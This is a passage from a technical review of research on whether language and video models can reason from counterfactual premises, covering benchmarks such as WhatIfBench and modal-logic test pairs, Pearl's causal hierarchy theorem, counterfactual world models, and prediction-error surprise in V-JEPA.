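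They also report that showing a model three solved examples made it less accurate. Under ordinary rules, average accuracy fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. However, they drew both the examples and the new question from the half of the commentaries that the fewest models had judged correctly. The questions were therefore harder, which could account for some of the decline.

*MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) reports how often errors match the familiar answer, though the study changed names and other details rather than rules. The researchers prepared twelve questions about each of 100 introductions to Wikipedia articles on famous topics, then made ten versions of every introduction with invented people, places, numbers and dates. Constraints kept totals adding up and events in the right order, so a question about the time between two events, for example, still required subtracting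 one date from the other.

All nine models did worse on the invented versions. On reasoning questions whose answers depend on the replaced details, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points. The largest drop for any one type of question was 15.7 points, for a small OLMo 3 model on inferences that involve neither arithmetic nor dates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy across all questions fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so it made about 1.8 times as many errors.

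If the models had been reciting facts, their wrong answers about the invented documents should often have matched the original answers. On reasoning questions, only 1.0% to 3.2% of the wrong answers did. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps models reason in some way other than by supplying a memorized answer. This counts against the simplest form of the frequency account, but the test is easy because an invented document about an invented space program contains little that would cue facts about Apollo.

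A completely invented document also contradicts nothing the model learned, because its details are all unfamiliar. A contradiction arises when only some details change, as when a real person is given a false birthplace. Tighidet and colleagues tested such mixtures and found that accuracy fell as the share of replaced details approached half, then partly recovered beyond that point. Mixing real and invented details thus seems to cause more errors than inventing all of them, as one would expect if learned facts interfere with stated ones.

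### Following the consequences

A shootout needs only one application of a changed rule, but many counterfactual premises lead to a chain of consequences, and there may be no single right answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built WhatIfBench from 220 such questions, taken from sites where people discuss alternate histories and strange physics. Of these, 113 concern STEM, 79 concern history and society, and 28 are hybrids. A typical premise is that smartphones never became widespread.

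Wang and colleagues score the explanation because several answers could be reasonable. A language model breaks each answer into claims and maps the causal links between them. The Process Metric is the share of these links that the answer explicitly supports, so an answer that supports six of its ten links would score 60. The Rubric Metric measures how well the answer meets criteria written for that question, such as whether it stays with the premise and covers the main mechanisms. The final score is the average of the two metrics.

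| Model | Process, STEM | Process, history and society | Rubric, STEM | Rubric, history and society | Final score, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 57.7 | 49.6 | 52.2 | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 64.9 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 43.2 | 52.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.4 | 49.5 | 55.8 | 52.7 | 55.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 68.4 | 52.3 | 53.8 | 50.6 | 56.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.1 | 57.7 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 59.1 |
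| GPT-5.5 | 72.8 | 57.4 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 64.6 |

All six models did better on STEM questions than on questions about history and society. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the more stable mechanisms in science, compared with the institutions and competing groups that shape history. But most of the advantage is in the Process Metric, where it is 8 to 16 points, compared with 2 to 5 points in the Rubric Metric. It also depends on the prompt. With a prompt designed for causal reasoning, GPT-5.5's Process score fell to 64.0 on STEM and rose to 68.3 on history and society. The gap may therefore have more to do with how explicitly a model states the links in its reasoning than with how well it understands physics or history.

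The Process Metric can't settle this because it measures whether an answer supports the links it draws, not whether those links are true, so a well-argued falsehood could score highly. The benchmark also has no matching questions about real events, so it can't show whether a model that scores 60 on a world without smartphones would do any better at explaining the effects of real smartphones.

Wang and colleagues' analysis of weak answers, those with a final score below 60, is more directly relevant to false premises. They labeled 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers and 30% to 39% of the other models' as drifting from the premise. Unsupported or missing causal steps were more common, at 49% to 70%.

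Lin and colleagues propose a test that needs no answer key, which they call double counterfactual consistency. A model answers a question, changes one of its assumptions and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. The test checks whether the first and third answers match:

DCC = 1 if the first answer equals the third, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a carton holds 12 eggs and 3 break, leaving 9. If 5 break instead, 7 remain, and if the number of broken eggs returns to 3, the answer should again be 9. The test checks whether the first and third answers match. A model that answers 9, 7 and 7 fails because it didn't reverse the change. A model that answers 8, 6 and 8 passes because the test is designed to measure consistency separately from accuracy. But a model that answers 9 all three times also passes, even though the change had no effect on its answers. The test doesn't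 check the second answer, which is the only one that depends on the counterfactual premise.

Lin and colleagues tried the method on six open models. On grade-school math problems, most models were more often accurate than consistent, while on short Python programs they were generally more often consistent than accurate. The researchers took the math result as a sign that models had memorized the problems. It could also have occurred because models had trouble writing a sensible change and then undoing it, which the researchers found to be a common source of failure.

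The method is useful even if it measures reasoning only loosely. On math problems with an added conditional statement, accuracy improved when the researchers kept sampling until the first and third answers agreed. Results on altered programs were mixed. The researchers also trained models to be consistent, but they had to stop training early because a model could learn to simply repeat its first answer.

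### When to doubt a premise

A model that accepted every statement in its prompt would do well on most of these tests, but accepting every statement isn't always desirable. A reader asked to suppose that toasters lower blood pressure should accept the premise for the sake of argument, but a reader who sees the same claim reported in a clinical trial should be suspicious.

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of case in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 clinical questions, each with reports of randomized trials, and replaced the treatment's name throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a dangerous substance such as mustard gas. Models could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

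Without the trial reports, the nine models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the replacement treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they answered much as they had for the real treatments, even when the replacement was a poison. Instructions to be skeptical helped only a little, and replacing the treatment still raised the average rate of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points in every model.

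Mo and colleagues also examined how a model's hidden states for the word "toaster" change as it processes text. They trained a probe to tell real treatments from everyday objects using hidden states for the terms without any surrounding text. They applied the probe to each mention of "toaster" in the altered trial reports, using the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The probe classified the word as an object at first, but consistently classified it as a treatment after about six mentions.

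The control used random sentences from other trials, with some of the nouns replaced by "toaster". The shift was incomplete in these sentences, so medical vocabulary alone doesn't explain it. One difference is that "toaster" always replaces a treatment in the altered reports, but replaces assorted nouns in the control. The probe may therefore be tracking the toaster's role in the text.

This is evidence that a text can override a learned association inside a model, as the structure account requires. But it comes from one word in one model, and a treatment may not cure anything. In nearly half of the original questions, the correct answer was that the treatment made no difference, so the model might represent the toaster as the treatment being tested without representing it as something that could work.

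### Possible worlds and accessibility

Counterfactual premises usually change what is true, but they can also change what is possible, or even the rules for reasoning about possibility. Logicians describe such changes precisely using possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be, and an accessibility relation, which specifies which worlds are possible from each world. "Possibly p" is true at a world if p is true at some world accessible from it, and "necessarily p" is true if p is true at every accessible world.

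For ordinary physical possibility, we can let the accessible worlds be those with the same physical laws as ours. Chilling a drink with fire is then impossible because it happens in none of them, even though it happens in worlds with other laws. This approach handles the inconceivable less well, because the standard theory gives every sentence a truth value at every world, and it is hard to see what value "she chilled the drink with yesterday" should have at any of them.

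Different accessibility relations support different inferences. For example, whether "p is possible" follows from "it is possible that p is possible" depends on whether accessibility is transitive, meaning that if a second world is accessible from a first, and a third from the second, then the third is accessible from the first.

To see how the inference can fail, suppose one world is accessible from another if their laws differ in at most one respect. World 0 is ours. In world 1, fire cools things. In world 2, fire cools things and ice heats them. Let p be the statement that fire cools things and ice heats them.

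| World | Accessible worlds | p | Possibly p | Possibly possibly p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | false | false | true |
| 1 | 0, 1 and 2 | false | true | true |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | true | true | true |

World 0 can access itself and world 1, and p is false at both, so p is not possible at world 0. But world 1 can access world 2, where p is true, so p is possible at world 1 and therefore possibly possible at world 0. *Same Formulas, Different Semantics* (Andrieu and Sileo, 2026) uses the same arrangement of three worlds to show that something can be necessary without being necessarily necessary.

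If accessibility is transitive, no such counterexample exists, because any world two steps away is also one step away. Otherwise, some world can be reached in two steps but not in one, as world 2 can from world 0, and the inference fails for a p that is true only in that world. The inference is therefore valid for every p if and only if accessibility is transitive. Accessibility is transitive when accessible worlds must have exactly the same laws, but not when they may differ in one law. The words "possibly possible" don't specify which rule applies.

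### Opposite answers from the same premises

This makes accessibility a useful test of whether a model follows a stipulated notion of possibility. Andrieu and Sileo wrote pairs of problems with identical premises and conclusions but different rules about worlds. They used automated theorem provers to verify that the correct answer is yes under one rule and no under the other. A learned association between the premises and the conclusion is the same in both versions, so it can't produce both answers.

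In one problem, the premise is that a signal is active and an alarm is sounding. The proposed conclusion is that every accessible world can access a world where both are true. The problem has two versions, and in both, every world can access itself. If accessibility always runs in both directions, the conclusion follows, because every accessible world can access the starting world. If accessibility is transitive but may run in only one direction, the conclusion doesn't follow, because there may be no way back.

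The main test has 160 pairs. Half contrast two-way with transitive accessibility, as in this example. The other half contrast a rule that objects cannot disappear as one moves between worlds with a rule that new ones cannot appear. The prompts state these rules in plain English, without logicians' names for them.

A model gets a pair right only if it answers both versions correctly. A model that ignores the rule gives the same answer twice and scores 0%, while independent random guesses score 25% on average. Under each rule, the conclusion follows in half of the pairs, so a model could score 50% without reading the premises, for example by always answering yes when the rule is two-way accessibility and no when it is transitive accessibility.

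| Model | Accessibility pairs | Object pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2% | 7.5% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.5% | 35.0% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.8% | 46.2% | 25.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 56.2% | 73.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning enabled | 91.2% | 85.0% | 88.1% |

Four of the five models scored below 50% when reasoning mode was off and they were asked to answer only yes or no. The two DeepSeek models scored far below random guessing, as happens when a model gives the same answer under both rules. Claude Sonnet 5 did better, and its score understates its performance because it gave a usable answer to both versions in only 72.5% of pairs. Among those pairs, it got 89.7% right.

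The models seem to give their usual answer whatever the premise, as the frequency account predicts, but that usual answer is hard to identify here. In a separate set of problems, Andrieu and Sileo left out the rules about accessibility. The models' answers then mostly fitted one familiar system of modal logic or another, but these defaults didn't reliably predict the models' mistakes when the rules were present.

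Scores also depended on how the prompt stated the rule. On 50 pairs from that separate set, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 38% when the prompt named the property, as in "transitive", 6% when it spelled out the definition, and 44% when it used formal notation. The three formats ranked differently for other models. If a model had a stable representation of accessibility and used it in its direct answers, its scores should not depend so heavily on how the rule is phrased.

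### A hidden capacity or a written procedure?

DeepSeek V4 Flash's score rose from 4.4% to 88.1% when Andrieu and Sileo enabled its reasoning mode, which generates a long intermediate text before the answer. The prompts were the same in both conditions, so the model had already learned what it needed about worlds and accessibility.

The model may have represented the problem correctly even though its short answers failed to show it. Short answers are a severe test because the model has to interpret a rule about worlds, apply it to a nested statement and check for counterexamples, all within the computation that produces a single word. People who can multiply three-digit numbers on paper often can't do it in their heads, and we don't infer that they know nothing about multiplication. On this reading, the 4.4% result reflects the conditions of the test more than what the model represents.

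Alternatively, the model may have learned a procedure that exists only as written steps. Logic textbooks teach readers to look for a countermodel by listing worlds, drawing the connections between them and checking the statement at each one. A model trained on such material could carry out the procedure in text without already having an internal variable for possibility. The text would record the worlds and connections, so the model would need to get only one small step right at a time.

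A derivation that Andrieu and Sileo quote looks like this procedure. It comes from a pair of problems that differ in whether every world must be able to access itself. Without reasoning, the model answered yes to both. When it reasoned, it considered a world that can't access any world. A statement that something holds at every accessible world is trivially true there, but the conclusion may still be false. The model correctly changed its answer to no for the version where worlds needn't access themselves.

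A model can write out its steps and still get them wrong. In an earlier pilot, Andrieu and Sileo asked GPT-4.1 to explain its reasoning in at most five sentences, and it got 30% of 50 pairs right. In one explanation, it argued that if a statement holds at every accessible world, it must also hold at every world accessible from those, because each world can access itself. That conclusion requires accessibility to be transitive. In the three-world example, world 1 can access both itself and world 2, but world 0 cannot access world 2, so a statement can hold at every world accessible from world 0 and still be false at world 2.

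Written reasoning helped less in the other studies. Tighidet and colleagues compared two versions of a small OLMo 3 model, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version was 15.0 points more accurate on factual documents and 12.6 points more accurate on invented ones, so the gap between the two kinds of document grew slightly. Raising the reasoning effort of GPT-OSS-20B didn't close its gap either. On WhatIfBench, the causal reasoning prompt raised GPT-5.5's final score from 64.6 to 67.3. Mo and colleagues found no meaningful difference between answers with and without written reasoning.

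One likely explanation is that these tasks are hard for different reasons. The problems about worlds state every rule the model needs, so the hard part is applying the rules step by step, and writing out the steps helps with that. In the medical study, the hard part is deciding whether to trust the reports at all. A model that takes the toaster trial at face value can reason carefully from it and still reach an absurd conclusion. Where the advantage comes from familiar names, those names may also help at each step of a longer derivation.

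The results favor the explanation that writing out the procedure changed the answers, because the researchers observed a difference after writing and did not look for a correct representation before it. In the broader set of accessibility problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its direct answer in only 6.4% of the pairs with usable answers, which gives little sign that the stated rule affected its direct judgments. The model could still have a correct hidden representation, since a model can encode information that doesn't affect its answers. Researchers could look for one by training a probe on hidden states from before the model starts writing and testing whether the probe predicts a rule's effect on new formulas.

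A learned procedure would still be a structured ability. It responds to changed premises and determines the answer, two things the structure account requires. It also works for both contrasts in the main test. But it has not been shown to draw on an internal variable for possibility that exists apart from the written steps.

Andrieu and Sileo's prompts supply the rules that the procedure needs, but prompts for everyday judgments may not. For example, a sentence about baking a cake inside a freezer does not include the facts that baking requires heat and that freezers remove it. To judge the event by a written procedure, a model would first have to select the relevant laws from everything it has learned, including many texts in which the laws are different.

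## Can counterfactuals be learned from records of what happened?

To judge events by the laws of the world, a model would first have to learn those laws from its training data, which mostly describe what happened. A text may report that a patient took a drug and died, and a video may show a boat steering north and drifting east. Neither shows what would have happened if the patient had not taken the drug or the boat had steered another way. Researchers in causal inference have worked out fairly exactly which of these missing facts can be recovered from records.

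### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

- Observation: how likely is Y, given that we see X? This is written P(y | x).
- Intervention: how likely would Y be if we made X happen? This is written P(y | do(x)), where "do" means that something outside the system sets X.
- Counterfactual: given that X and Y in fact happened, how likely is it that Y would have been different if X had been different?

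Pearl explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions about association and intervention. Experiments answer interventional questions but not counterfactual ones, because nobody can go back to the patients who took a drug and see how they would have done without it.

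Defining all three levels precisely requires a structural causal model. The model consists of a set of variables, a probability distribution over unobserved background conditions, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that computes the variable's value from other variables and the background conditions.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. A quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug saves every resistant patient who takes it, but everyone else who takes it dies. Without the drug, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors usually prescribe the drug to patients with hypertension, which in this example only resistant patients have.

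| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What share of the patients who took the drug survived? | 74% |
| Observation | What share of the patients who did not take it survived? | 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it? | 25% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if nobody took it? | 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who died without the drug, what share would have survived with it? | 2% |

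The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave it to the patients it helps, but giving it to everyone would be worse than giving it to nobody.

Answering the counterfactual question takes three steps. The first is to infer the background conditions from what happened. Out of 10,000 patients, 4,830 die without having taken the drug, and 105 of these are resistant. The second is to change one mechanism, by replacing the doctors' prescribing rule with one that gives these 4,830 patients the drug. The third is to predict the outcome with everything else unchanged. The drug would have saved only the 105 resistant patients, 2.2% of the 4,830. Answering an interventional question takes only the last two steps, applied to the whole population.

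### Two models that only a counterfactual can separate

In the medical example we knew the mechanisms. Usually we have only data, and different sets of mechanisms can produce the same data. Let X and U be independent fair coin tosses, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. We can see X and a third variable, Y, but not U. In model A, Y = U. In model B, Y = X xor U, which is 1 if exactly one coin is heads and 0 otherwise.

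| X | U | Y in model A | Y in model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each row has a probability of one quarter, so each of the four combinations of X and Y occurs a quarter of the time in both models, and observation can't distinguish the models. Experiments can't either. If we set X to 1, Y equals U in model A and the opposite of U in model B, but Y is a fair coin either way. If we set X to 0, Y equals U in both models. If we set Y directly, X is still a fair coin in both.

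Now suppose we have seen X = 0 and Y = 0, and ask what Y would have been if X had been 1. In both models, U must have been 0, so we keep U at 0, change X to 1 and compute Y. Model A gives 0 and model B gives 1, even though the two models make the same predictions for every observation and every experiment.

Bareinboim and colleagues give nearly the same example, in which a patient took a treatment and died. A randomized trial shows that the treatment makes no difference to the survival rate. Two models fit that result. In one, the patient would have died anyway, and in the other she would certainly have lived without the treatment. The trial can't show which model is right, though the answer might determine who is to blame for her death.

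Experiments do narrow the possibilities. Suppose that 90% of patients recover when treated and 20% when untreated. The share who would recover only if treated must then be at least 70%, the difference between the two rates, and at most 80%, the share who don't recover when untreated. For the coins, the same reasoning gives a range of 0 to one half for the share of cases in which Y would be 1 if X were 1 and 0 if X were 0. Model A is at the bottom of this range and model B is at the top.

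### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that ambiguity like that in the coin example is the rule. One level "collapses" to a lower one if the complete facts at the lower level determine all the facts at the higher level. According to their causal hierarchy theorem, collapse almost never happens.

"Almost never" here means that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of showing a collapse. Exceptions can still exist, just as a number drawn at random between 0 and 1 can be exactly one half even though the probability of that is zero. The proof assumes a finite set of observable variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops. It compares models with the same observable variables and assumes nothing else about their mechanisms.

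Observational data alone are never enough to answer every question about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) reaches the same conclusion in a more general setting. Experimental data can be enough to answer every counterfactual question, for example when the relation is deterministic. If experiments show that Y is always 1 when we set X to 1 and always 0 when we set X to 0, the two bounds from the treatment example meet, and we know what Y would have been in every case.

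A special case of collapse involves language models themselves. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) treats a language model as the causal system and finds that all three levels take the same form if one conditions only on the variable at the start of the causal chain. This makes it easier to work out what a model might have written in response to a different input, but it doesn't help the model work out what would have happened to a patient.

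The theorem holds for any amount of data or computing power, so training a larger model on more records of the same kind doesn't avoid it. A network biased toward simple functions might still learn model A because A ignores X, and it would be right if the world worked that way, but the records couldn't confirm it. The theorem implies that some higher-level questions, but not necessarily all, are unanswerable from such records alone. Even those can often be answered with added assumptions about the mechanisms.

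### A boat in a hidden current

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026), a study of world models (networks that predict the consequences of actions), gives an example of such an assumption. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which encodes each video frame as a list of numbers and predicts the next frame's list instead of its image.

Suppose a pilot steers a boat on a chosen heading while a current the camera can't see pushes it off course. A standard world model predicts the boat's average final position over all the currents it might meet. Once the boat has arrived, we can ask where it would have ended up on a different heading in the same current. The model returns the average for the other heading, without using the boat's actual position to learn about the current.

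The study proves that training on factual transitions alone can't solve this problem, however much data there is or however large the model. Suppose one action leads to U, a number evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The other action also leads to U in one possible world, but leads to 1 − U in another. Each action's outcomes are evenly distributed in both worlds, so the factual data look the same. But if the first action led to 0.9, the second would have led to 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

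The proof also rules out generative models as a general solution. Such a model produces an outcome by transforming random noise, so one could infer the noise behind the observed outcome and reuse it for another action. But one can also relabel the noise separately for each action, which changes the counterfactual answers without changing any factual prediction. In the two-coin example, model B is model A with the faces of the hidden coin swapped whenever X is 1.

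The assumption that removes the obstacle is that the action and the disturbance act as separate forces, as a boat's engine and a current do. Over a short time, changing the action then changes the outcome by about the same amount whatever the disturbance was. This gives a simple rule:

counterfactual outcome = observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

Suppose the model predicts that the boat will travel 10 meters east on the heading it took and 4 meters east on another. It actually travels 13 meters, so the current must have added 3. On the other heading it would have traveled 13 + 4 − 10 = 7 meters. The rule needs only two predictions from the existing model and no extra training.

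To see why the transition must be short, let h be its duration. For smooth motion under separate forces:

outcome = starting state + h × (effect of the action) + h × (effect of the disturbance) + terms of order h²

Subtracting the outcomes of two actions under the same disturbance cancels the disturbance's direct effect. Only the last terms still mix the two forces, because each force moves the boat to a place where the other acts on it slightly differently. If C limits the size of those terms and the world model's factual predictions are exact, the mean squared error is at most 4C²h⁴. When different disturbances lead to distinct outcomes, the variance due to the disturbance is of order h², so the error as a share of that variance is O(h²). Once transitions are short enough, halving their duration divides the bound on this share by about four.

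No method that uses the same information can improve on this rate in the worst case. But we can't determine from either the bound or factual data how short is short enough for a particular system.

The study tested the rule on rendered simulations of a robot hand, a ball-in-cup toy, a reaching robot arm and liquid transport. The measure, counterfactual R², is the share of the variance in the true counterfactual outcomes that a method explains. A negative value means the method did worse than always predicting the average.

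| Method | Counterfactual R² on the four simulators |
|---|---|
| World model alone | 38% to 46% |
| True simulator, averaged over possible disturbances | 49% to 51% |
| Copying the observed outcome | 7% to 44% |
| Rule applied with an outcome from a different disturbance | −15% to 6% |
| Rule applied with the observed outcome | 86% to 96% |

The rule improves results from 38–46% to 86–96% without changing the world model. Copying alone does poorly, and outcomes from other disturbances make the predictions worse, so neither copying nor a generic correction can explain the improvement. The rule even outperforms the true simulator, because the outcome contains information about the disturbance that the simulator lacks. An underwater vehicle was harder and needed sixteen times as much factual data to reach 90–94%.

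These figures come from favorable conditions. The researchers designed the disturbances to account for about half of the variation in outcomes. They also applied the rule to physical quantities such as joint angles, which a separate network estimated from the model's features, and training that network required labeled frames. The rule explained 73% to 94% on the same four simulators when applied directly to the features.

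The rule fails when the assumption is false. Suppose there is no current, but the boat's worn motor delivers half the usual thrust, so the boat travels 5 meters when the model predicts 10. With a weaker command, for which the model predicts 4 meters, it would have traveled 2. The rule gives 5 + 4 − 10 = −1, which means the boat would have moved backwards. On the simulated robot hand, the rule explained 87% to 89% of the variance when an external load pulled on the palm. When a fault scaled the commands, the figure fell to about −12%, compared with 41% to 42% for the world model alone. Collisions also caused failures, even when the researchers replaced the learned model with exact averages from the simulator.

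Records may reveal a scaling fault, because such a fault makes outcomes vary more under larger commands. They can't confirm that the forces are separate, since outcomes vary equally under both actions in the worlds with U and 1 − U. Knowing that the forces are separate requires physics, a simulator or trials that repeat the same disturbance with different actions. The researchers supplied that knowledge here, so their results don't show that a network would discover the rule by itself.

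### Learning from counterfactual examples

A network can learn a similar rule if it is trained on the answers. Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025) show this in *Counterfactual reasoning: an analysis of in-context emergence*, using small models trained from scratch on sequences of numbers. Each sequence contains pairs (x, y) generated by y = βx + u, where β is fixed within a sequence and u is noise that differs from pair to pair. The model then receives the position of one earlier pair and a new value of x, and must predict what that pair's y would have been.

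Suppose that β is 2 and the chosen pair is (1, 5), so the noise is 3. If x had been 4, y would have been 2 × 4 + 3 = 11. The model sees neither β nor the noise. It must estimate β from all the pairs, look up the right one and adjust its y:

counterfactual y = observed y + β × (new x − observed x)

This is the rule for the boat again, with βx in place of the world model's prediction.

A transformer with the same architecture as GPT-2 came close to the lowest possible error when trained on enough pairs. Three kinds of recurrent network also learned the task but needed more pairs. Miller and colleagues then trained transformers with some parts removed. Those with only attention layers still learned the task, while those without attention didn't improve with more pairs. Spreading a fixed total of eight attention heads over more layers generally helped, which makes sense because the task requires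 copying a value from earlier in the sequence and then transforming it.

The models also learned tasks with nonlinear functions and with noise that multiplies the result instead of adding to it. In another test, they successfully continued a simulated history of predators and prey from a different starting point while keeping the random influences of the original history. A simple recurrent network had the lowest error on this test and the transformer had the highest, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

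Miller and colleagues identify a condition that makes such tasks solvable. Given the mechanism and x, each value of y must correspond to exactly one value of the noise, so that we can infer the noise from the observed outcome. They also assume that the background causes of x and y are independent, which rules out a hidden common cause.

These assumptions aren't enough to learn counterfactuals from factual records. Both coin models meet them, since U is Y in model A and X xor Y in model B. The experiment provided the missing information by training the transformers to predict the true counterfactual outcomes, which the researchers could calculate because they had written the equations. A transformer trained the same way on the coins would be given the correct answer, 0 or 1, and would soon learn which coin model was correct. The study shows that transformers can carry out a counterfactual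 computation and apply it to new sequences, but not that they would learn it by predicting what happened.

The researchers also found that errors were lower when the training sequences came from a wider variety of distributions. This was true on test sequences from a different distribution too. Variety can also help with identification. Suppose we replace the hidden coin U with one that lands heads 90% of the time. In model A, Y is usually 1 whatever X is. In model B, Y is usually 1 when X is 0 and usually 0 when X is 1, so we can now tell the models apart by observation alone. This works only if we can assume the mechanism stayed the same when the coin changed. Text from many sources might contain such variation, but it isn't labeled to show what stayed the same.

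### Text contains more than observations

The theorem may seem to matter less for language models, because text contains more than records of what happened. It also includes reports of controlled experiments, instructions that describe the effects of an action, and counterfactual statements such as "If she had left earlier, she would have caught the train." A model trained only on text therefore has access to descriptions of other people's interventions, even though it makes none of its own.

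Text can also describe mechanisms directly. The sentence "Y copies the hidden coin and ignores X" is enough to tell the two coin models apart, which no number of recorded tosses could do. According to the short note *3 layer causal hierarchy*, computing a counterfactual requires a structural model or properties of one. Textbooks describe many such properties. A model could also learn the separate-forces assumption by reading, since it is a fact about boats and currents.

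The objection is right that the theorem doesn't rule out a language model learning about counterfactuals, because the theorem applies only to learners with nothing but lower-level information, and text contains more than that. But a written counterfactual is weaker evidence than the training answers in the synthetic experiment, because its writer never saw the alternative either and may be wrong about the mechanism. If everyone who wrote about a treatment with no average effect assumed that it had no effect on anyone, a model could learn that assumption from them without being able to check it.

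Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Parrots* that having causal facts in the training text is different from being able to reason causally. A model may correctly answer that altitude affects temperature because people have written so, without having inferred it from measurements of altitude and temperature. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly by exploiting correlations between causal statements in their training text. If they are right, a model should fail on causal questions for which the text provides no suitable statement.

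This reply is strongest against tests that use familiar causes. It doesn't explain as easily why many models can follow newly stipulated rules in tests with counterfactual premises. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer also learned it from others, yet they can use that knowledge to reason about a particular smoker. A model that learned a mechanism from a textbook and applied it correctly to new cases would be doing more than repeating the textbook, even if it couldn't have discovered the mechanism on its own.

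*Robust agents learn causal models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) gives a reason to expect some systems to do more than repeat what they have observed. It proves that an agent which makes nearly optimal decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The proof recovers this model from the agent's choices by gradually increasing the share of cases in which a change occurs and noting when the agent switches to a different decision. It then infers the underlying probabilities from these switching points.

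The result is conditional, and nobody has shown that language models meet the condition for the world at large. The proof also covers only decisions that affect the agent's payoff but not the rest of its environment. The causal model it recovers can be used to answer questions about interventions, but not about counterfactuals. An agent betting on Y would do equally well with either coin model if the changes affected only X. It would have to tell the models apart only if the hidden coin changed or if its payoff depended on judging past cases correctly.

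### What could happen and what would have happened

Judging whether an event is possible is a different task from working out what would have happened. For the coins, models A and B disagree about what Y would have been after X = 0 and Y = 0, but agree that either value of Y could occur when X is 1. In general, a result y is possible after we set X to x if at least one background condition that could occur would produce it. For variables with finitely many values, this means:

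P(y | do(x)) > 0

This is a question about intervention. Unlike a counterfactual question, it can be answered without knowing which background condition was present on a particular occasion. We can't tell whether the patient who died after treatment would have lived without it, but some untreated patients do survive, so we know that survival without treatment is possible.

Records of what happened can fail to show what an intervention would do. Suppose that two lamps have always been on or off together. If a sensor turns on the second lamp whenever the first is lit, no one can light the first and leave the second dark. If both lamps follow a hidden timer, someone can do so while the timer is off. The records are the same in both cases. Unlike the question about the patient, this one can be tested simply, by switching on the first lamp while both are off.

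The causal hierarchy theorem shows that some interventional questions cannot be answered from observational records, but it does not show that questions about what is possible are among them. Records can answer many questions about possibility. For example, if people have baked cakes in air fryers, then it is possible to do so. To judge whether a cake can be baked in a freezer, a model has to apply what it knows about heat to a case nobody has described. Whether a model can generalize in this way depends on how it learns, which the theorem does not address.

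A system can also answer counterfactual questions without representing what is possible. The rule for the boat often gives accurate answers, but it doesn't check whether they could happen. For the worn motor, it had the boat moving backwards, which no amount of wear could cause. *Counterfactual World Models* reports a similar problem when the rule adds and subtracts whole images instead of positions. The result shows a dark imprint and a blurred copy of the boat, a scene that no heading or current could produce.

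## Are video models surprised by impossible events or by unfamiliar ones?

Researchers made the blurred double of the boat, an impossible scene, from a world model's predictions. They can also show a model an impossible scene and measure how far it differs from what the model predicted. Suppose a ball rolls behind a screen, and when the screen drops the ball is gone. If the model's prediction is further off for this video than for a matching one in which the ball is still there, researchers take this as a sign that the model predicts hidden objects will continue to exist.

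This is called a violation-of-expectation test, and it comes from research on infants. An infant sees two similar scenes, one of which is physically impossible, and the experimenters compare how long the infant looks at each. Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman used such a test with five-month-olds in 1985. Experimenters interpret longer looking as surprise, although an infant might also look longer at a scene because it is more eye-catching. To reduce this problem, they usually first show the infant similar scenes until the novelty wears off.

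For a video model, "surprise" means prediction error. The videos form minimal pairs, and their impossible events break physical laws, which fills a gap left by text studies that use examples such as a stamp discovering a cure. The videos can't test inconceivable events, such as a cake baking inside a sigh, because such events can't be filmed.

### Prediction error as surprise

*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) tested V-JEPA, a video model developed at Meta. V-JEPA is a JEPA, like the world model in the boat example, and it has the same limit on counterfactual questions because it learns only from factual video.

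V-JEPA has an encoder, which turns video into lists of numbers called representations, and a predictor. During training, the researchers hide large blocks of a clip, and the predictor estimates the representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. A slowly updated copy of the encoder processes the whole clip to produce the representation that the estimate is compared with. Because the model predicts representations instead of pixels, it can learn to leave out details that are hard to predict, such as the exact flicker of leaves.

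To measure surprise, the researchers hide the future. The model receives a few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. If the prediction is the list p₁, …, pₖ and the encoder's representation of the actual frames is a₁, …, aₖ, the surprise at time t is:

S(t) = |p₁ − a₁| + … + |pₖ − aₖ|

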